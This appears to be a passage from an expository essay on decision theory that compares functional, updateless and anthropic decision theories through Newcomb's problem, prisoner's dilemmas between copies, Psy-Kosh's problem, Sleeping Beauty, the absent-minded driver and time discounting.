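| UDT1.1 | Its whole policy | Looks up the act at the end | Pays |

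A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes illustrates the formula. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Assuming she would take both boxes if box B were empty, her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, if her output on "full" is to take only box B. If it is to take both, her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million, because her calculation includes the case in which box B is empty, which would have a 99 per cent chance of occurring if her output on "full" were to take both.

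The formula evaluates one output at a time, as UDT1 does. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, and that the choice between the two versions matters in some problems with several agents but not in any of the problems they discuss.

### Two programs in a prisoner's dilemma

Two identical deterministic programs run far apart on identical inputs. Each program's only goal is to get money for itself. Each can either have $1,000,000 sent to the other (cooperate) or take $1,000 for itself (defect). Yudkowsky and Soares use the same payoffs for a pair of human twins.

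| First program | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Both programs reason this way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist says that the two cells in which the programs act differently cannot occur, because one function produces both acts. The choice is then between $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, so both programs cooperate.

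The argument for cooperating does not require the programs to be kind, to have met, or to expect another round. It requires no prior commitment either, since neither program has seen anything it must disregard. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating, because one program's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis showed that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other program as the predictor.

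Some who favour cooperating describe the situation more dramatically. If each program has a whiteboard, whatever the first program writes on its board immediately appears on the other's, even if the boards are light-years apart. The first program can write anything it likes, so it seems to control a distant event faster than light.

### Why this sends no information

A signal has to give the receiver information that depends on the sender's situation. If f is the shared program and x is the shared input, each board shows f(x). The distant site already has both f and x, so the text on its board doesn't depend on the other site.

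Now suppose the first program sees a local lottery result s and tries to report it. Its board shows f(x, s), while the distant board still shows f(x). Since s does not appear in the second expression, the distant board is no more likely to show one text than another when the lottery result changes. The news has only made the boards stop matching. (Quantum correlations between distant sites carry no signal either, though they have another origin.)

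The distant act also could not have differed from the near one. If a cosmic ray flips a digit on the Mongolian calculator, the screen on Neptune does not change. Both screens would change only if the product itself were different, and no one can make it different. In the same way, a program's deliberation settles what its copy does because both carry out the same deliberation, and the copy would do the same even if the first program had never run.

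The word "control" is therefore misleading if it suggests that one site could use the link to make the other do something it would not have done anyway. The case for cooperating requires only that a program deciding what to do should not count on outcomes in which the same function gives two different answers to the same input.

### How alike the computations must be

For exact copies, Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. An algorithm, such as "multiply by X", has an output that depends on its input. A computation, such as 678 × 987, has every input specified, so its output is the same wherever it runs. Two copies of a program that receive different inputs therefore run the same algorithm but different computations.

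If one copy sees a blue hat and the other a red one, they will still act alike if the program ignores hats. But if one copy sees a light that means the other has already chosen, its reasoning might well change. Whether cooperating after seeing the light would make the other copy's cooperation more likely depends on how the program handles both inputs. The formula of functional decision theory relies on the graph G to specify this relationship.

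Recognising a copy can be hard too. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can tell that an opponent runs the same algorithm if the code is disguised or written in a different programming language. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or the ordinary sum in a notation where the sign means "positive", and the physical machine seems to fit both descriptions.

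A defender can answer that this case doesn't affect the decision. On either description, anyone who knows what one calculator shows knows what the other will show, and that is the dependence an agent needs. Yudkowsky and Soares also take no position on whether computations exist as objects, and their predictors need only represent the agent accurately, not run its code. The answer is weaker when the match is only partial, because the agent then has to know how much the other's behaviour would change if its own did.

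Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the opponent cooperates, and 0 if only the agent does. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent should still cooperate. At these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the opponent matches the agent more than 75 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 50.05 per cent.

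These figures assume that if the agent acted differently, the opponent would too. A correlation between their acts does not establish this. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, against 10 per cent of those who do not, because a gene makes people both chew gum and develop abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers, and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. Whether someone carries the gene does not depend on the output of their decision procedure, so a timeless agent treats the gene as fixed and chews.

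Most pairs of people fall somewhere between the gene and the twin programs. Two people with similar training may tend to cooperate in the same situations, partly because they reason alike and partly because of habits that reasoning wouldn't change. Only the shared reasoning should count, and we can't separate it from habit using observed frequencies alone.

### Supposing a false output

If a deterministic program outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it cannot output "defect" on that input, just as 678 × 987 cannot equal 669,168 (it equals 669,186). Yet the agent has to consider what would follow if it defected. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" a counterpossible. A theory of logical counterfactuals would specify what changes under such a supposition and what stays the same.

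Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by taking the graph as given. In 2017 they acknowledged that no one had a general method for finding the graph's logical links from observation and experiment, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an alternative that uses proofs instead of the graph. Let A be the agent's program and E the program of its environment. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the procedure looks for a policy π such that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if A outputs π, then E yields this outcome", and it returns the first such policy it finds. In the case of the extortionist with a virus, the best outcome for the stock trader is to lose nothing. Because the extortionist's model of the trader would refuse whenever the trader would, the axioms prove that refusing leads to that outcome, and the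 procedure returns "refuse". Identifying the copies of the agent is left to the proof search, so no one has to specify where they are.

This definition is appealingly short, but running it requires knowing which proofs exist, and it cannot handle an environment that depends on chance. A deeper problem is that in logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose a program always outputs Low in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. The axioms prove that the program does not output Med, and therefore also that if it outputs Med, it receives 3. The procedure may then recommend Med over High.

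The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If the axioms proved that it would not choose π, it would find a proof that π leads to the best outcome and so choose π, contradicting the first proof. So if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that it would not choose π. But the procedure can evaluate only its own options and fails on a program that always outputs Low, so it does not show what it means for a program to have done otherwise.

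Conditional probability is not an easy substitute. It is undefined for an output with probability zero, and giving every output a small probability creates another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who almost always takes the $1. She takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs her, and then she needs a hospital check-up costing $1,000. Conditional on taking the $100, she loses $900 overall, so an evidential reasoner takes the $1, and taking the $100 remains a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her.

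Yudkowsky and Soares defend their approach by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That comparison works best while the answer is unknown. In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky says that an agent may entertain an impossible world as long as it cannot yet see the impossibility. But an agent who understands functional decision theory can be nearly certain that she will take one box, and she must still be able to suppose that she takes two.

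The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, raises this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an agent's suppositions worked like that, every output would lead to every outcome. If they don't, she must stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that they refute, which makes her probabilities incoherent. Schwarz also asks whether we may hold fixed the function's answer to one problem when we suppose that it gives a different answer to another. If not, the theory might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

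Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function, and argue that it doesn't help. The predictor modelled the function the agent actually runs, so she would also have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved differently. This is a good objection when the predictor read the agent's code before she acted. Schwarz may be able to answer it if "the kind of agent who chooses A" already includes whatever a good predictor would have noticed, but that answer would need to specify which of her other features change when she supposes she is a different kind of agent.

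### Whether such agents do better

Schwarz's other objections concern the recommendations themselves. In one of his cases, a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. You will never face another blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. His objection targets the refusal to update, so someone could accept it and still cooperate with an exact copy, since that case involves no demand or observed choice to update on. Schwarz also thinks the advice to cooperate is wrong.

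Schwarz's Procreation case tests the dependence directly. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, which makes his life worse than a causal decision theorist's would be. A defender could deny that father and son faced the same inputs, but Schwarz can stipulate that they did.

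Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only for problems in which the outcome depends on the agent's own actual and counterfactual behaviour. Procreation falls outside that class, because the outcome depends on what the father did. They also exclude problems that reward agents for using a particular decision procedure, such as one in which Omega pays people simply for updating. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair by this standard, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they reach the decision. The restriction is reasonable, but it means that the claimed advantage does not extend to every environment an agent might meet.

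Schwarz suspects that in a world like ours one could get most of the benefits by building a causal decision theorist who cares about others and has a vengeful streak. Such an agent cooperates with a copy because it values the copy's welfare, and resists blackmail because it would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that the theory's potential advantage is robust, and has the theory compete directly with its rivals in an evolutionary simulation. On Schwarz's view, such results will vary with the environment and with what the competing agents care about, so a simulation would need to include his vengeful altruist to answer him.

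A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a contest in which a causal agent gets a higher payoff than a timeless one. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against one of Omega's programs, which follow timeless decision theory and think their opponent is equally likely to be timeless or causal. Mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. For one of Omega's programs, cooperating is worth 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, while defecting is worth 1, since a timeless opponent would defect too. Omega's programs therefore cooperate, so a causal program gets 6 and a timeless one gets 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed success, because Omega's programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, not only to what you choose.

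He added that they might defect against anyone who submits a causal program, to discourage the practice, and that he did not know who "acts first" in such a contest. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game with the same difficulty. A human and an agent that can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human reasons that the agent will foresee his number, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

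## When copies or forgetful agents must act at several points

Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1 in 2010 because of a small game in which two copies of one agent each look for the best output for their own input and end up with nothing.

### Two copies that must choose differently

Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks option A or option B without contacting the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one. Both care about the combined total, so their interests don't conflict.

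Suppose copy 1 follows UDT1. To evaluate A, it needs to know what the program would return for input 2 if it returned A for input 1. Dai considers both possible answers. If A for one copy implies A for the other, then by symmetry B implies B, and the copies get nothing whichever option copy 1 picks. If A implies B, then by symmetry B implies A, and either option earns the full $20. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

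UDT1.1 puts the number aside and compares whole mappings from numbers to options.

| Mapping | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| 1 to A, 2 to B | A | B | $20 |
| 1 to B, 2 to A | B | A | $20 |

Two mappings tie for best, and both copies have to settle on the same one. If each tossed its own coin, they would follow different mappings half the time, and would then both pick A or both pick B. A fixed rule avoids this, such as taking whichever mapping comes first alphabetically. The rule must not use the copy's own number, because a rule like "take the best mapping that gives me A" would lead both copies to pick A.

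Identical copies share a tie-breaking rule because they share all their code, but two programs written by different people might break ties differently. If Omega labelled them with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, one program might list spades first and the other clubs. Both would find the same two best mappings, but they could still fail by choosing different ones.

McAllister replied that a UDT1 agent can also win this game if its mathematical intuition, the function M, is suitable. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will pick B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will pick A. Copy 1 then expects $20 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 expects the reverse, and both predictions come true. Nesov called this cheating, because a suitable M can make an agent choose any option in any problem, including the worst one.

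McAllister then looked for conditions on M that don't mention the winning answer. The agent must be certain what would follow from each output, and its expectation about the output it actually gives must come true. Its expectations about the other outputs must match what would have happened if someone had intervened in the program to change only that output. In Dai's game exactly two versions of M meet these conditions, and both win. They correspond to the two best mappings, so the designer still needs something like alphabetical order to choose between them. Nesov thought the demand for certainty unreasonable, because nothing in the problem determines which of the two is right.

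Dai was not sure that McAllister had answered Nesov, and asked whether the method would extend to players who want different things. In his example, two players who are otherwise identical each choose C or D. They get nothing if they choose alike; otherwise the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Dai could see no principled way for them to decide who gets the 5, and McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general. UDT1.1 doesn't help, because it needs one utility function to rank the mappings. Dai suggested that one might first have to specify a fair way of merging the players' preferences.

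### Ten people and one donation

Learning your number in Dai's game gives you no evidence about which mapping is better. In a problem due to Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong user, the observation is informative, and acting on it makes everyone worse off. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it as follows. Ten people want to raise money for the same charity. They go to separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. He makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider" if it lands heads, and nine of them deciders if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider but not how many others there are, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

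| Coin | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (one decider) | $100 | $700 | Cannot happen |
| Tails (nine deciders) | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

Beforehand, a plan for everyone to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700, so they agree on "nay". Then one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so her probability of tails rises to 0.9. If all the deciders say "yea", the expected donation now seems to be 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. She and every other decider therefore want to switch to "yea", but if they all do, the average donation falls from $700 to $550.

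The decider's probability is correct. In one commenter's version of the problem, an outsider decides alone after opening one of the ten doors at random. If the outsider finds a decider, she should say "yea", which is worth $910 on average. If she finds someone who is not a decider, heads has probability 0.9, and she should say "nay" for a certain $700. Her overall average is $805, so she benefits from the same update that misleads the participants.

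The outsider says "yea" only when she has found a decider. But the original problem always has at least one decider, so if the group's policy is "yea", the answer is "yea" whatever any particular person has learned. Each participant is a decider half the time, and in those cases the policy brings in $910 on average. In the other half, other people carry out the same policy, and it brings in an average of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. The policy's overall average is therefore $550. The participant's recalculation was right for the cases in which she is a decider, but it left out the other half, in which the policy does badly.

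Another correction is to credit each decider with only her share of a joint decision. After tails she is one of nine deciders, so her share of "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and her share of "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These amounts are in the same ratio as 550 and 700, so she keeps to the plan.

She might instead take the other deciders' answers as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. If she expects them to say "nay", she also says "nay", because "yea" would cause a disagreement after tails and is worth only $10. If she expects them to say "yea", she says "yea", because it is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. Each plan is therefore stable once the group has adopted it. The "yea" plan is a person-by-person optimum, which is a joint policy that no member can improve by changing only her own rule. An agent who compares whole policies by the prior rejects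 the "yea" plan because it is worth $150 less than the "nay" plan.

### Deciding without knowing which copy one is

Psy-Kosh's problem involves no duplication or amnesia, but a similar difficulty arises in problems about self-locating belief, which is belief about which person or copy one is, or what time it is. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes working out what to do in such problems without first settling what to believe.

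His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, she takes a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wakes again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. Halfers hold that on waking she should still give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake. Thirders say one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

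In Armstrong's version, Beauty can pay £x at each awakening for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants money only for some cause outside herself. On Sunday she can see that always buying would lose £x once after heads and gain £(1 − x) twice after tails. On average this yields ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. This resembles a thirder's bet, but the calculation uses only the coin's original probability of one half.

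The answer changes with what she values.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause outside herself | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Only herself, identified by physical continuity | £2/3 |
| Only herself, identified by psychological continuity | £1/2 |

When gains are averaged, the two gains of 1 − x after tails count as one, so the sum is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), or ½ − x. The selfish cases are clearest if Beauty does not exist on Sunday and the experimenter creates one person after heads and two after tails. A physically selfish Beauty gives no weight to a heads world where the experimenter created her twin instead. A psychologically selfish Beauty values whoever exists after heads, since that person is just like her. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

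If Beauty has a Sunday self and her copies share her goals, Armstrong needs to assume only that an agent can commit its later selves, unless they forget the commitment or have different preferences. For newly created copies, he also assumes that a problem's history doesn't affect the right choice. For selfish copies, he also needs to assume that two problems should get the same answer if they allow the same joint decisions with the same payoffs. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object to this assumption because it treats the copies' decisions as linked.

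Armstrong extends the method beyond identical copies by defining a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "We will decide alike." A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an observer outside the problem would have. Armstrong describes the theory as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for self-locating problems.

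The deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem can link their choices by assuming that all deciders give the same answer. At the coin's original odds, "yea" is then worth $550 and "nay" $700, so they say "nay". Suppose instead that the organiser paid each decider the same sums for her own use, and that she cared about nothing else. Under the prior, the policy "yea" would be worth 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100 = $455 to each participant and "nay" 0.5 × 700 = $350. The better policy would now be "yea", which agrees with the decider's updated judgement, because she gets nothing in the cases where she isn't a decider.

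Linkings also explain why UDT1 went wrong in Dai's game. If both copies believe "we will choose differently", each thinks either option will work, both pick A, and the belief turns out to be false. Armstrong makes the same point about identical copies in general. The belief "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but the copies earn nothing. To earn $20, they need a linking that mentions their numbers, such as "copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B". Two such linkings exist, so this theory also needs a shared tie-breaking rule.

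Agents who differ can link only some of their choices. Armstrong supposes that each Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. They can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Between those prices, the assumption could lead the one who values the coupon more to buy it and the other to refuse, which would make the assumption false. Armstrong calls the theory incomplete until it includes an agreed way to divide the gains between agents who differ. Dai met the same difficulty with payoffs of 5 and 4.

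A bet cannot settle whether the halfer or the thirder is right without an account of what each decision controls. A thirder who counts only the present purchase values it at 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, and buys below £2/3. A halfer who reasons evidentially counts both purchases after tails and also buys below £2/3. But a thirder who counts both purchases would pay up to £0.80, and at any price above £2/3 she loses money on average. She has given tails extra weight because it contains two decisions, and then credited each decision with the results of both. Psy-Kosh's decider made the same mistake in a problem where tails contains nine decisions.

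*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout in additive problems, where the total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs for each occasion on which the agent acts. A halfer who follows the same theory sometimes does not. At a price of 60 pence, for example, a causal halfer refuses the coupon, although a policy of buying would gain 10 pence on average. The result requires additive payoffs because otherwise the value of one act depends on what the agent does on other occasions. The paper starts from a more complex game by Shaw (2013), who argued that the thirder decides wrongly in it and the halfer rightly, under either decision theory.

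### The absent-minded driver

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe a man driving home on a highway with two exits. If he takes the first, he ends up on a frightening road, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he cannot remember whether he has passed the first. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the problem in 1997. It is a game of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what it once knew or did.

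The driver has only one possible observation, "I see an exit", so his policy is a single probability q of continuing when he sees one. By the prior it is worth

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he could not randomise, his best policy would be to always continue, which is worth 1.

Now he sees an exit. If he follows the best policy, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Of every five exits he sees, three are first exits, so he gives the first a probability of 0.6. Suppose he uses this to choose a new probability r of continuing, which he will apply at this exit and at any later one. He maximises

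0.6(4r − 3r²) + 0.4(4 − 3r),

and gets r = 1/3. This seems to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping to his plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit gets only 1 on average, instead of 4/3.

He could object that 0.6 is the wrong belief for someone who continues a third of the time. If he adjusts the belief and his probability of continuing until they are consistent, he gets q = 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19 under the prior, still less than the original plan. As in the coupon case, he gives extra weight to trips that contain two decisions and also treats each decision as changing what he does at both exits.

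Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed a solution in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). At each exit, the driver controls only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. He also knows that he will be in the same state of mind at both exits and so reach the same conclusion. A probability of exiting is therefore acceptable if he has no reason to change it at one exit when he expects to use it at the other.

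With q = 2/3, leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he leaves at the second exit with probability 1/3. If this is the second exit, continuing gets him 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Only 2/3 passes this test, because continuing here would be better if he expected to continue with a lower probability at the other exit, and leaving would be better if he expected a higher one.

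Milano and Perea write that, at a belief of 0.6, leaving has a higher expected utility than continuing. This is true if "continuing" means driving past every exit, which is worth 1, but if the driver continues at this exit and follows his plan at the next, the two choices have equal expected utility.

### When deciding one exit at a time works

The repair agrees with the best plan because both weigh the same gain and loss in the same proportion. At the first exit, which the driver always reaches, continuing rather than exiting gains him 4 − 3q. At the second, which he reaches with probability q, continuing loses him 3. As q rises, the policy's expected value under the prior therefore changes at the rate (4 − 3q) − 3q = 4 − 6q. A driver at an exit weighs the same gain and loss by his probabilities of being at each exit, 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). These are also in the ratio 1 to q, so he wants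 to continue more often exactly when doing so would improve the policy. At the best randomised policy no small change is an improvement, so he is content to follow it.

The argument relies on small changes, so it does not cover a driver who cannot randomise. His best policy is always to continue. When he follows it, he is as likely to be at the second exit as at the first, so leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and continuing 1. Leaving still seems better if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed. But if he leaves at one exit, he leaves at both, so he would take the first and get 0. He needs to compare the two policies he can actually follow, which are always continuing, worth 1, and always leaving, worth 0.

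A plan can also pass the test without being the best one. In an invented variant, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and reaching the motel is worth 1.5. Suppose the driver plans always to leave. When he sees an exit, he is sure it is the first, and he expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. So he leaves and gets 1, although always continuing would have given him 1.5. This resembles the ten people who all say "yea" because each expects the others to. A driver who compares whole policies would choose always to continue.

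*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether a causal decision theorist with the right self-locating beliefs would endorse the policy that is best according to the prior. In one of its general definitions, a theory of such beliefs takes a decision problem and a policy and assigns probabilities to the agent's possible situations and to the actions that follow. These probabilities must not depend on the utility function. Otherwise, one could choose the beliefs to fit the desired act, which was Nesov's objection to McAllister's first answer to Dai's game.

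Milano and Perea offer two solutions of their own. In one, the driver is uncertain where he will be absent-minded: at neither exit, only at the first, only at the second, or at both. If he is absent-minded at an exit, he drives past it whatever he planned, then forgets the exit. A plan to continue is worth 1. A plan to leave is worth 4 times the probability that he is absent-minded only at the first exit, plus the probability that he is absent-minded at both. When he notices an exit, he learns that he isn't absent-minded at both. If he were, either plan would have taken him to the motel, so ruling out that possibility cannot change which plan is better, and he has no reason to revise his choice. As they acknowledge, this reformulates the original story, in which he is fully aware of each exit when he reaches it and only forgets it afterwards.

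Their other solution keeps the original story but divides the trip into two periods. Pairing each period with each of the three final destinations gives six possibilities. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out one of them, that it is the second period and he has already taken the first exit. Updating on this leads to a probability of continuing, q, of about 0.53. The same figure comes from dividing the policy's value, 4q − 3q², by 1 + q and maximising the result, where 1 + q is proportional to the chance that he sees an exit in a randomly chosen period. The division favours a lower q because a driver who leaves sooner sees fewer exits.

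| Method | Probability of continuing | Average payoff by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, and the repair by Aumann, Hart and Perry | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Milano and Perea, with time periods | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Changing both exits, with belief and plan made to fit | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Changing both exits, with belief fixed at 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Milano and Perea argue that 0.53 is time consistent, despite appearances, and that it is the only answer that protects the driver from a Dutch strategy, a set of bets that he would accept when offered but that together guarantee him a loss. They also object to treating the driver as two agents who choose independently, which is close to what Aumann, Hart and Perry's repair does. An updateless driver need not treat himself as two agents, because he evaluates one rule for both exits. If the bets are part of his problem, his policies include rules for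 accepting and refusing them. Refusing every bet beats any policy that guarantees a loss, so he can continue with probability 2/3 and turn the bets down.

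## Whether reason demands consistency, and how alike time and space are

The case for choosing by policy has so far been that agents who do so expect to get more, judged by the prior. A stronger claim is that an agent whose choices defeat each other is irrational, however things turn out. Philosophers have debated this claim mostly for choices made at different times, and one of their main arguments compares time with space.

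### Is nearness a reason?

A donor may prefer to help the nearer of two villages because the road to the other is bad. If her only reason is the distance itself, her preference looks arbitrary. It seems just as arbitrary to prefer a smaller pleasure today to a larger one next month only because today is sooner. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, calls this the non-arbitrariness argument and finds versions of it in Adam Smith, Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. Sidgwick held that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them.

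An agent that accepted this would stop discounting for distance in time or space. It would rank $150 on day 11 above $100 on day 10 whatever the date, and project B above project A from every branch on the road. Conflicts caused by discounting would disappear, but those caused by news or a shared payoff would remain.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, extends the complaint from preferences to decisions. Under standard decision theory, an agent should choose whatever is best at the time of decision, which gives the present a special role even if the agent does not discount at all. Greene argues that this makes agents less successful when others can reliably predict what they will do. He proposes "inceptive maximization", on which an agent follows the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. This comes close to updateless choice, but Greene supports it by claiming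 that it makes agents more successful. He can't support it by objecting to arbitrary dates, because it replaces one privileged date with another. The proposal also has no obvious counterpart in space, which has no natural starting point.

Greene recommends complete neutrality in preferences, toward the past as well as the future. Most people want their pleasures ahead of them and their pains behind them, and few philosophers object. But once the past counts, time is more like space. Exponential discounting could not make the branches beside project A and project B agree, and it fails in the same way once one of two pleasures is over. Suppose value halves with each day of distance in either direction, and the agent can have a pleasure worth 100 on day 0 or one worth 150 on day 1. On day 0 the two are worth 100 and 75 to the agent, so it takes the first. On day 1 they are worth 50 and 150,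 so it wishes it had waited. These are the same figures as for the two branches.

Callender describes an exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. Extending the exponential formula unchanged into the past would remove the regret, but yesterday's pleasure would then count twice as much as today's, and last week's far more. Nobody values past pleasures this way. However, the branch beside project B can act on its preference, while the agent on day 1 can only feel regret.

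### Three conditions on dated preferences

Callender points out a gap in the argument that most people are inconsistent. That argument combines Strotz's theorem, that only exponential discounting keeps every plan intact, with experiments that often find hyperbolic discounting. Callender uses three conditions defined by the economist Halevy, each about how an agent ranks two dated rewards.

| Condition | The ranking stays the same when | Hyperbolic discounter |
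|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | both rewards move later by the same amount, and the date of judgement doesn't move | Fails |
| Consistency | the date of judgement moves, and the rewards don't | Fails |
| Invariance | the rewards and the date of judgement move together | Satisfies |

Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. Most experiments ask all their questions on one day, so they test only stationarity. Someone who fails that test may still be consistent if she weights outcomes by calendar date, as with Strotz's birthday champagne. Callender reports a field experiment in which Janssens and colleagues questioned people in rural Nigeria on two dates. About 43 per cent of them violated consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity, and violations of invariance were the most common. A hyperbolic pattern in a single sitting is therefore weak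 evidence that someone will later reverse her choice.

Callender then gives what he thinks is the best case for requiring exponential discounting. The threat of exploitation supports consistency, and non-arbitrariness supports invariance. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, which, with some standard axioms, implies the exponential formula. He rejects both supporting arguments. Moving the whole world a year later only renames the years, so it is trivial that preferences should stay the same. When the passage of time changes more than the dates, it brings ageing, uncertainty and new tastes, which are good reasons to value things differently.

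He suggests treating discounting over time as we treat discounting over distance. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump or a trailhead because of smells, noise and roads. Nobody looks for a correct discount rate per kilometre, or blames a stable personality trait when someone departs from it. On this view, the comparison with space gives no formula for discounting over time.

That argument is persuasive about people, whose reasons come mixed together. It is less conclusive for the agents in decision theory, because we can stipulate that a discounter is certain of both rewards, will not age and cares only about the dates. Callender grants that such preferences are logically possible but doubts that we can learn much from them about how we should choose.

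### Later selves as other people

One may compare time with space and conclude that "now" should matter as little as "here", or compare time with personal identity and conclude that "now" may matter as much as "I".

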